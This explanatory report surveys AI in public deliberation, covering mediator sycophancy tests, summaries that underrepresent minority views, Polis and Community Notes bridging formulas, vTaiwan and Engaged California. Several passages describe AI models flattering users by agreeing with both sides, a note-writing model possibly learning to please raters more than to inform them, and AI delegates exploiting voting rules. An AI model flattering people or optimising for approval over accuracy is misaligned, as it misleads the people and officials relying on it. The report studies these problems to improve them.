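A model that often agrees with its users may be flattering them or may share their opinion. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tells these apart by presenting both sides of a question. The model it tested agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. On tea and coffee, it agreed with both sides, which is flattery. The distinction matters because hiding who said what won't remove a stable opinion. A mediator with stable political opinions could also push thousands of separate groups in the same direction.

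The evidence on slant is less direct. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving a group out of a summary from misstating its position. It cites a study in which GPT-2, BART and T5 favoured left-of-centre opinions when summarising social media posts, but those models are far too old to be good evidence about current ones. Political questionnaires for chatbots may not help much either. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) is designed to test how stable the scores are, with the hypothesis that they depend on the language, wording and format of the questions.

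Testing the mediator on its actual job would be more useful. Researchers could give it eight left-wing opinions and four right-wing ones, then reverse the numbers with opinions of similar quality, and check whether its statements shift by the same amount each time. They could automate part of the scoring with the method in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), which rates texts from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing their wording with speeches in the US Congress. These ratings correlated only modestly with other measures of slant, so people from both sides should also read the statements.

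### Some people's views are easier to miss

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. The summaries represented participants who said their opinion differed from most people's less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs, but only about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups of similar sizes differed by at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

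People who thought they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, which may have made their views easier to overlook. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the summaries usually represented these less well too. The two groups hardly overlapped, so a mediator could neglect both the resident who feels alone in their view and the one who mentions an underground stream that nobody else has noticed. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the scores came from a model whose judgments correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), though general-purpose chatbots did much worse as judges.

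A small-group mediator can make similar mistakes earlier. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers what members want when it chooses the finalists. If it predicts Nadia's wishes badly, it may discard a draft she would have loved without her ever knowing. Protecting the worst-off member doesn't help if the machine is wrong about who that is. Developers could check for such errors by showing people some rejected drafts and comparing the prediction errors for different groups, such as native and non-native speakers.

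In another good test, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members rated the statements 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, which shows that the system was using what people wrote. Researchers could repeat the test for each social group. If leaving out older people's opinions didn't change how much older people liked the result, the mediator probably wasn't using those opinions.

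### Approval is not the same as fairness

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering AI more. Training a model on such ratings could encourage flattery, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that this wasn't the main cause in three small open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the flattery score they had afterwards. The training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Larger commercial models may differ, but developers who fix only the preference data will probably leave much of the flattery in place.

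A mediator can also reward approval after training, by choosing the statement it expects members to like most. All four neighbours might give a 7 to a plan that sends the clinic's traffic down the next street. Every rule in the table would choose that plan, because none counts the people who live on that street. Approval can also mislead within the group if Nadia gives a statement a 5 because the mediator has persuaded her that nothing better is possible.

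Researchers should therefore measure fairness separately from approval. They could ask each member whether the statement treats the others fairly, and ask the people on the next street what they think of it. They could also check whether the statement mentions each member's main objection, even if that member voted for the statement.

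## Can AI carry public deliberation to a city or a country?

To learn how a whole city would use its vacant sites, the council has to hear from thousands of residents who will never meet. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes the usual choice as good deliberation for a few people or shallow participation for many. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Open comment periods reach far more people, but participants rarely respond to each other and officials struggle to read everything they send. AI could ease this trade-off because software can prompt people to reflect, moderate their discussions and summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person.

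AI has already made large consultations easier to run, but whether it has given the public more influence is less clear. That influence seems to depend mostly on what a government promises before the consultation starts.

### From an invitation to a decision

Suppose the council runs an AI-assisted consultation about its vacant sites. Something can get lost at every step:

1. The council recruits participants. An open invitation attracts people with spare time and strong opinions. A random sample is better, but those who accept may still differ from those who decline.
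2. It collects votes on short statements, written comments or interviews. Residents may not think of an option that the questions leave out, and a short statement has little room for conditions.
3. Software groups similar people or comments. A comment that connects housing with flooding may end up under only one of those headings.
4. A language model drafts a summary, which may omit rare concerns or present a split as agreement.
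5. The council asks participants to correct the draft. If it skips this step, nobody outside the office is likely to find the errors.
6. The council sends the result to whoever makes the decision, who may have decided already or be free to ignore it.

AI helps most with grouping and summarising comments, but it can't correct mistakes made earlier in the process. For example, if only homeowners commented, even a flawless summary would leave out tenants' views.

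### How Polis finds agreement

Many consultations use Polis, an open-source platform that replaces discussion with voting. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone, which prevents most quarrels. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike near each other, then divides them into two to five opinion groups.

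Polis also looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2),

and multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 give a statement without votes a neutral estimate of one half. The Computational Democracy Project, in *Group Informed Consensus*, explains that this score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". It is a form of bridging, which means selecting items that people who usually disagree both approve of.

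Suppose 400 residents vote on two statements, and Polis finds one group of 300 and another of 100.

| | Agree in group of 300 | Agree in group of 100 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 270 | 20 | 72.5% | 271/302 × 21/102 ≈ 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 195 | 60 | 63.75% | 196/302 × 61/102 ≈ 0.39 |

Statement 1 is more popular overall, but statement 2 has the higher score because most people in both groups support it. The score works like the product rule for the four neighbours' ratings, except that it multiplies each group's approval instead of each person's rating, so the group of 100 counts as much as the group of 300.

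Opponents therefore count for more when they vote alike on other statements too. A third statement that 75% of each group supports would have only ten more supporters than statement 1 but would score about 0.56, three times as much. Weighting opposition this way makes sense if concentrated opposition means that one community would bear most of the burden, but it is a value judgment. The related platform Remesh reflects a slightly different one. It scores each statement by its lowest approval rate among groups that the organisers usually define beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

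The result also depends on how Polis draws the groups. If it split the same 300 residents into three groups of 100, with no change in anyone's opinions, statement 1 would score 0.15 and statement 2 only 0.16. This matters in practice because Polis updates its groups as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous grouping. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and, where possible, recalculated the groups from the final votes alone. The number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, so a council should check whether its favourite statements still score well under other reasonable groupings.

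The organisers and the software also influence what people vote on. Gelauff found that organisers typically wrote 23 opening statements, and that about half of the conversations hid new statements until a moderator approved them. A typical conversation had 128 statements, but participants averaged about 33 votes. Polis tends to show people statements that others agree with. Of two otherwise similar statements with ten votes each, one that everybody supports is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everybody rejects. (Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made Polis choose among statements with equal probability.) High agreement at the end may therefore partly reflect which statements people saw.

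### Taiwan's promise to answer

Taiwan's vTaiwan consultation process is the longest-running national use of Polis. Its first test was in August 2015, on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project. The magazine Shareable reported 3,000 survey participants, while another account gives more than 4,000. MIT Technology Review reported that as people refined their statements to win more votes, seven won almost universal approval. One of these, "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime", is too vague for anyone to oppose, but another, which would let a driver join several fleets, is specific enough to put into law. Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's first digital minister, took the seven statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government then adopted rules along the same lines.

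According to an account that nishio quotes in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, Taiwan's government agreed either to act on the points of consensus or to explain, point by point, why it could not yet do so. According to an article on a Harvard website, vTaiwan had been used 26 times by August 2018, and government action followed 80% of the time. That high rate partly reflects which topics the government accepted. In *Trailblazers of digital participation*, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, notes that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan. The foundation also says the process favours educated, tech-savvy people and now mainly deals with digital policy.

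More recent vTaiwan consultations can be small. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that in a December 2024 consultation on AI regulation, 104 people voted online and 44 volunteers attended a workshop. Polis found five opinion groups among the online voters, averaging about 21 people each. With groups this small, a few more participants could change which statements win.

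Taiwan recruited more carefully for a national assembly on AI and false information in March 2024. Tang said the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people who together were statistically similar to the population. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* describes how they met in online groups of about ten, on a platform run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. AI only facilitated the discussions, and participants had to persuade the rest of their group before an idea could go further. But according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies, 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners, so the assembly as a whole was probably less representative than Tang suggests.

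Tang said that more than 85% of the members were happy with the final package and that the others could live with it. Rules on online advertising then became law quickly, though it took closer to four months than the two Tang gave. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the cabinet approved the drafts in May and the legislature took another two months.

Tang says deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94% throughout 2025. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the assembly, because Taiwan also launched a broad anti-fraud campaign in 2024. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, describes the campaign's AI detection tools and its platform for reporting scam advertisements. The public was already angry about fraud, so the government might have passed similar laws without the 447-person assembly.

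### California asks three times

Engaged California, a state programme, first asked residents how to recover from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. It invited more than 3,000 people, and more than 900 took part, according to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald. Policy and disaster experts used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 options, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. Residents then cast 3,977 votes, or about 209 per option, and the five most popular options became an action plan. Burying power lines ranked first, with average support of 92%.

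Each of the five had average support of at least 82%, partly because people rated the options separately and didn't have to choose between them. Choosing between buried power lines and faster permits on a fixed budget would probably have divided them more. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) praises the civil tone of the discussions but says that short written exercises generally cannot settle such trade-offs. Weinberg's organisation, Carnegie California, is a partner in the programme, which makes this criticism more credible.

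The state lists many actions as responses to the plan, but some came too early to be responses. In March 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up the burying of power lines. The programme's first phase only began that month and lasted until 16 May, according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*. Residents had not yet voted on any options, so their support can't have started the work, though it may have helped keep it going.

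A second round, in 2025, asked state employees how to make government more efficient. The third, in 2026, asked all Californians about AI and work. The plan, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), was to begin with open questionnaires and then have a smaller group that reflected the state's workforce discuss the ideas live. In a state of about 39 million people, more than 2,700 took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. They most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use.

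The state said in October that the recommendations would "help guide policy decisions" (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026), a much weaker promise than Taiwan's. Newsom had signed a set of AI laws two weeks earlier (Governor of California's office, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Officials may have seen the public's answers before then, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those answers changed anything.

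### Public input into AI companies' rules

AI developers also set rules that affect millions of people when they decide what their models will do for users. In an early experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had about 1,000 US adults use Polis to help draft principles for a language model. Meta held a Community Forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford's CDDRL, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that the organisers recorded participants' views before and after they deliberated. In the moral graph exercise, Americans also gave their views on how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases.

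These exercises show that ordinary people can give usable advice about a model's behaviour. They don't give the public any power over it, because the companies choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. No public vote determines the contents of Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, for example. Companies have a reasonable case for keeping this control. A thousand Americans have no obvious right to decide for users in Kenya or Japan, and a company remains legally responsible for its product whatever a panel recommends. A company could still publish each recommendation with its reply, as Taiwan's government agreed to do.

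Some campaigners want the public to have a more permanent role. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* calls for citizens' assemblies to be at the centre of international AI governance. In September 2026, the campaign was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

### Do summaries keep unusual opinions?

*How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes how the California Office of Data and Innovation carefully used AI to read 2,477 comments from 1,469 employees in the state's second round. The office first planned to count which solutions people proposed most often, but the comments were too long and complicated. Instead, researchers sorted a sample into themes by hand, a language model labelled the rest, and staff checked its labels. Most comments received four or fewer of the 65 subthemes, but the model sometimes assigned all 65 to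 a comment it couldn't classify. Staff can easily spot that mistake, but a plausible but wrong label is harder to notice. This is a good reason to publish the sorted comments along with a summary, as the office did.

The best measurements come from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the 18-model study that found AI summaries represent people with minority opinions less well. It also reports the gap for opinions with unusual content, which averaged 0.03 on one question and 0.04 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1. These gaps are roughly half the difference between the overall scores of the best and worst models, which was about 0.07. Buying a better model may therefore help less than telling the model to look for rare opinions and checking that it did.

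In the main tests, summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, then levelled off. The tests stopped at 300 opinions, so a city's 10,000 comments may cause new problems, though current models may do better than the 2025 models tested. The study compared models only with one another, not with human summarisers, and AI may well leave out less than an overworked official would.

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might group these under a general category such as "community impact". Weinberg wants independent tests of whether AI tools preserve rare views about as well as people do, and would bar tools that fail. Participants should also be able to see how a system classified their comments and flag mistakes.

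As a simple check of its own, a council could have someone read 300 random comments. If 200 of the 10,000 mention the neighbourhood, the reader has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of them, but only a 3% chance of finding the one letter about an underground stream. To find letters like that, it helps to have a model read every comment and list each factual claim that appears only once, even if most of those claims turn out to be wrong.

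### Simulated residents

To save time, a council could ask a language model to play 10,000 residents of different ages, incomes and neighbourhoods instead of consulting the public. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help citizens take part, not replace them, because people revise their views and come to understand their opponents only by doing the thinking themselves. They also point out that language models lean towards Western cultural values and that training data often underrepresents minority views.

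The simulation might still predict average opinion well but rank the statements wrongly. Mistakes about a minority do the most damage when the council uses a rule designed to protect minorities. Suppose the simulation gets the group of 300 residents exactly right but predicts that 50 people in the group of 100 will agree with statement 1, when only 20 do. Predicted overall support is 80% instead of 72.5%, which looks tolerable, but the statement's Polis score rises from 0.18 to 0.45, so it now beats statement 2.

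Simulated residents also can't report a stream that isn't in their data, and real residents have no reason to feel bound by what simulated ones agree to. Simulations seem more useful for rehearsals, in which a council could find confusing questions or missing options before it asks real people. Before relying on them for more than that, the council should compare the simulated answers with those of real residents, separately for each group and on local questions that the model hasn't seen.

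### Reading comments or acting on them

Advocates of public deliberation have more than three decades of experience with how governments respond to its recommendations. *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (Leighninger, 2026) concludes that good recommendations from very well-run processes often have no effect on policy, while simpler processes sometimes change it, frequently for reasons that have little to do with their quality. Governments tend to follow through more when they commit beforehand to vote on the recommendations or to respond publicly by a set date. Attention from many residents outside the process also helps, since officials answer to the whole electorate.

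This evidence comes from comparing cases, so the promises may not be what made the difference. A government will more readily make a promise when it expects to like the answer. Narrow questions also tend to meet less resistance than big, contested ones. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their county government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations. A county can act on advice about its own offices much more easily than a state can restructure its labour market.

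Leighninger notes that the public can form a considered view within months, while big policy decisions often take years, so the political will may be gone by the final vote. Faster processing doesn't solve this problem, but making deliberation a regular part of government can help. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, panels of citizens study ballot measures, and even voters who had only heard of the panels' work changed how much political influence they felt they had.

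Such feelings are a poor measure of influence, though. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used an AI tool to find and read comments from city council meetings. Afterwards, the share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%, although they had only read other people's comments. The share who correctly answered a question about how the meetings work also rose, from 53% to 74%, so the tool was useful. But a council could use a similar tool to make residents feel heard without changing any decisions.

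Whether anyone has a duty to act on public opinions seems to limit the programmes described here more than the work of processing those opinions. At two minutes each, one person could read all 1,289 wildfire comments in about 43 hours. Careful analysis takes longer, but a state government can manage it. With 100,000 comments, reading alone would take more than 3,300 hours, and AI would help substantially. It could also help offices with few staff. Weinberg likewise thinks the main constraints are political and bureaucratic, including a shortage of public employees who can choose and audit AI tools.

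A duty to act on a consultation should not oblige a government to adopt every recommendation, because 2,700 volunteers have no mandate to overrule a legislature. Taiwan's rule that the government must adopt a recommendation or explain why not suits most consultations. To make the result binding, a government would need at least a random sample of participants, real trade-offs for them to weigh, and a legal basis for handing over the decision. Even when the result isn't binding, a consultation could get credit for policies that officials had already planned. To guard against this, officials could publish their plans before it starts. A state that runs many consultations could also choose at random which ones come with a promise to answer every recommendation within 90 days, then compare how many recommendations become policy with and without the promise.

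## Can AI help design fairer voting and allocation rules?

A council that promises to act on residents' views still has to decide how to combine them. That choice can determine the result, as it did for the neighbours. AI can help by writing options nobody had proposed, finding proposals that appeal to people who usually disagree, or searching for new rules. Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X. The other methods are supported more by mathematics than by practical experience.

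### Five statements for a hundred people

Suppose 100 residents have each written about what the city should do with its vacant sites, and the council wants five statements that represent them all. If it simply picks the five most popular and 60 residents want housing, all five may be about housing. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed a method that gives smaller groups their share. A language model predicts how highly each resident would rate any statement, and writes new statements that a given number of residents would rate highly. A fixed procedure then builds the list:

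1. Find a statement and 20 residents such that even the least satisfied of the 20 rates it as highly as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list and set those 20 residents aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 residents, and continue until everyone has a statement.

If the model does its part perfectly, the result has a property called balanced justified representation. Each statement represents 20 residents, and there is no group of 20 who would all rate some other statement at least 5 while each rating the statement that represents them below 5. The same holds for any rating in place of 5, and for every statement anyone could have written.

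To prove this, suppose 20 residents would all rate a statement about parks at least 5. Until the procedure sets one of them aside, it could still choose that statement. If it chooses a different one, the 20 people it sets aside must all rate that one at least as highly as the least satisfied park supporter rates the parks statement. The first park supporter it sets aside therefore gets a statement they rate at least 5.

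Among any 20 people with a shared view, only one is guaranteed a statement they rate 5 or higher, and the other 19 may do worse. The guarantee covers more people in larger groups. If 40 residents support parks, at least 21 of them must get such a statement, because any 20 who missed out would have a valid complaint.

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn the views of 100 US residents on abortion into five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but accepted it in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 other residents to rate the statements, and assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

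Asking GPT-4o for five representative statements worked nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three who felt less than well represented. The researchers also used each list to look for complaints about the other. The largest group with a shared complaint had five people for the formal method and nine for the simple request, both far short of 20. The formal method's average result was only slightly better, so its main attraction for a council is protection against a bad result.

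### When the predictions are wrong

GPT-4o predicted people's ratings well, with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows how such errors affect the guarantee. A fast version of the procedure can lose it, but a slower version that tries many more candidate statements keeps a weaker one. If predictions are off by at most β points, and the ratings of newly written statements fall short by at most δ points, the guarantee weakens by 2β + δ points. For example, with β = 1 and δ = 0, if 20 residents would all give a missing statement a 6, they can be sure only that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 4 or higher.

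The model may also fail to find the most popular statement. If the statement it finds has only 80% of the best one's support, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 to have a claim. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no procedure with equally unreliable predictions can reduce the loss of 2β + δ points, so a better voting rule can't make up for a model that predicts people's views poorly.

These formulas depend on the largest error, which an average of 0.93 does not show. Errors may also be concentrated in one group. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) points out that a model may predict too many Democratic votes for a particular group, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If the model misses five of the 20 park supporters, it counts only 15, too few to earn a statement. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that predicted preferences could improve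 estimates of overall opinion even though the model represented some citizens less accurately than others.

As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the model's list. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of the participants' statements gave 20 people a valid complaint. Real votes would be especially useful because much of the later testing relies on models. For example, Boehmer and colleagues' improved tool beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on comments from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, but the scores came from GPT-4o.

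Similar mathematics could help chatbots represent a whole country when they answer contentious questions. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) show how a chatbot could consult perhaps ten simulated people from a pool of 1,000. The pool needs to grow only very slowly with the population it represents. This reduces the computation needed, but the guarantee of representation still depends on how closely the simulated people resemble the real ones.

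### A veto that depends on the size of the group

Five statements can represent a disagreement, but a city often has to choose one plan. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, gives too much power to slight majorities. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult.

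Their alternative gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share s of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the possible statements to it. A 2% minority could block the insult, because its members prefer 99% of the statements to it, which is more than the required 98%. At least one statement always remains unblocked if the method allows a small margin of error.

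This rule would help Nadia, whose three neighbours loved a tall building that would darken her windows. As a quarter of the voters, she could block it if she preferred more than three quarters of the possible plans to it. If a thousand neighbours loved it, she would have to prefer more than 99.9% of the plans to it, so one person could not easily overrule a whole city.

But somebody has to decide which plans count as possible. If a property developer supplies a model that mostly generates plans for even taller buildings, Nadia will prefer few of them to this one, so she will lose her veto. Chooi and colleagues say voters must broadly accept the source of the statements.

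### How Community Notes finds agreement

On X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, which makes this a form of bridging. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the system, describes a formula that predicts the rating from rater u for note n:

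predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ, the note's intercept, is how helpful the note is apart from its viewpoint. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of these two numbers is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The software fits the numbers to all past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and the resulting scale closely matches political leaning. A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 for X to show it.

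Suppose every left-wing rater has a viewpoint of −1, every right-wing rater has +1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. Two notes each receive 100 ratings.

| | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | Overall | Intercept iₙ | Viewpoint fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.5 | 0 |

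Note A is more popular, but the formula attributes much of its support to its viewpoint. The formula predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from users on the right and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from users on the left. Another thousand positive ratings from the right would leave these predictions unchanged. Viewpoint can't explain why both sides like note B, so the formula attributes that note's support to the intercept. As a result, X shows note B but not note A.

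The real system also penalises large values for intercepts and viewpoints, so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for viewpoints, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note that would have an intercept of 0.5 without the penalty therefore needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

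*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses only one scale of viewpoints to avoid fitting the model to noise. The formula can therefore still count a note as having broad agreement if it appeals to both left and right but divides cities from rural areas. A council using the method for local disputes would have to check that the scale captured the divisions that mattered there.

### What Community Notes catches and misses

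Community Notes seem to be accurate, at least on some topics. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Speed is a bigger problem. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the notes that became public did so a median of 6.2 hours, and an average of 21.7 hours, after they were written.

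Reposts fall by nearly half once a Community Note appears on a post, according to research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). But by then the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. If the note halves the spread to the remaining 20%, it reduces the total audience by only about 10%.

Many misleading posts never get a public note. In October 2026, the company NewsGuard found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims NewsGuard examined about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Volunteers may also avoid posts that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that the posts people judged hardest to check received a public note 5.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the easiest.

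Some posts go without a note because bridging requires agreement, so a true correction can fail if one side rejects it. A social network can function without those notes, but a council can't leave every disputed site empty. Bridging is therefore better for choosing which proposals to discuss than for making a final decision, unless people have also agreed on what happens when nothing passes.

Raters can also abuse the system. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's public code on simulated ratings. In realistic simulations with honest raters, the code failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of them. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at X, found in *Gaming Consensus* that coordinated users could push up to 10.7%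 of below-average notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. X has since added defences, and the full system has other protections that Selvam and colleagues did not test. Copying the basic formula without such protections would therefore be risky.

### AI writes the notes and people rate them

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, though only people can rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, with the smallest difference on the right. But X published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, so the penalty for having few ratings affected them more.

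Other AI writers did better. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes over seven months. Miller and colleagues report that helpful notes per day had risen 86% by September 2026. In June, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the published notes while using only 22% of the ratings, partly because software deleted drafts unlikely to succeed. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had no human-written proposal.

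These figures measure approval, not accuracy. X trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful, so the model may learn to please raters as well as inform them. Independent fact-checkers could test the notes' accuracy by checking a random sample of published notes without knowing who wrote them.

The success of X's AI writer also gives the company more influence. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), an article for the news site Indicator, reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all notes published in September. X created the system partly to give users some of the company's power. Users still decide which notes to approve, but X increasingly writes the notes they choose from. AI can also write more notes than people can rate, and 88% of notes still lack enough ratings for a verdict, a share that has hardly changed in three years.

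### A rule that wins votes

Researchers can also use AI to search for the rule itself, as Raphael Koster and colleagues did in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). People played an online investment game for real money. Players could keep what they had or put it into a shared fund that benefited everyone, and the designers had to decide how to divide the proceeds.

Suppose one player starts with 10 coins, another starts with 2, and each contributes 2. Both would receive the same amount under equal shares, or under a rule that pays people according to how many coins they put in. A rule based on the fraction of their coins they put in would give more to the poorer player, who contributed everything. All three rules sound fair, but they reward different behaviour.

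The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and learns which ones earn a reward, in this case players' support. The AI's rule partly made up for unequal starting wealth and gave less to players who contributed little. When people played under this rule and a rival one and then voted, the AI's rule won a majority. It was also more popular than standard rules and rules that human players had designed.

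This was an early demonstration that AI could find a rule people liked after experiencing its effects. But players could vote for a rule that exploits a minority. If most players start with little, a harsh tax on the richest player may win easily. A city would also have to deal with people who move away, hide income or lobby for exceptions, which a short game can't reproduce. Before using such a rule for real budgets, a city could try it on a small fund for several years and look separately at the people who did worst.

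### Looking for ways to cheat

Language models can help test rules before anyone uses them. Chooi and colleagues had ChatGPT invent statements and simulate different people's preferences, then compared several voting rules. The Schulze method and simple plurality voting sometimes chose statements that large minorities would have wanted to block. Statements that a language model wrote directly did well, but did much worse when the model wasn't properly adapted to the population. Like the council's simulated residents, these simulated voters are useful mainly for trial runs.

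Another approach is to look for dishonest ballots that benefit the voter. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that some always exist if three or more options can win, no single voter dictates the result and the rule doesn't use chance. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether language models find them. Its elections are small enough for a computer to try every possible ballot, so researchers can tell whether a manipulation helps the voter.

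It is easy to check every way a voter could misreport their ranking when three voters rank three options. There are 216 combinations of honest rankings, and in each one every voter has five dishonest alternatives, which makes 3,240 cases. With ten options, a single voter has more than 3.6 million possible rankings. AI systems could search these larger elections for weaknesses in the rule without trying every case, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that the rule had none.

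A voting rule that rewards people for misstating their preferences is a bigger problem when everyone has an AI delegate. Few residents would spend an evening working out how to exploit the rule, but a loyal delegate could do it in seconds. Election organisers should therefore test a rule against voters who have such help, even if people have voted honestly under it for decades.

### Rules that people can't follow

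If Nadia loses under a rule she can't understand, she has little reason to accept the result. This is a serious objection to Community Notes. Its formula fits on one line, but X uses it to estimate about nine million numbers every hour. Ratings of other notes can affect a note's score, and Selvam and colleagues found that rating a note as not helpful can occasionally raise its score, which most voters would find absurd.

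Because the code is public, experts can check that X follows its published rule. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Such checks help protect against secret favouritism, but they don't give a volunteer a simple reason why their note failed.

A complicated search can find a simple rule. People don't need to understand reinforcement learning to judge a proposal that everyone should be paid according to the fraction of their money they contributed. Researchers could look for the shortest rule that closely matches what an AI system has learned, then let people try both versions and vote. If the short rule is almost as popular, there is little reason to use the complicated one. The American kidney allocation rule, which has ten variables, suggests that people can accept some complexity if they have had a say in the rule and can see what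 it achieves.

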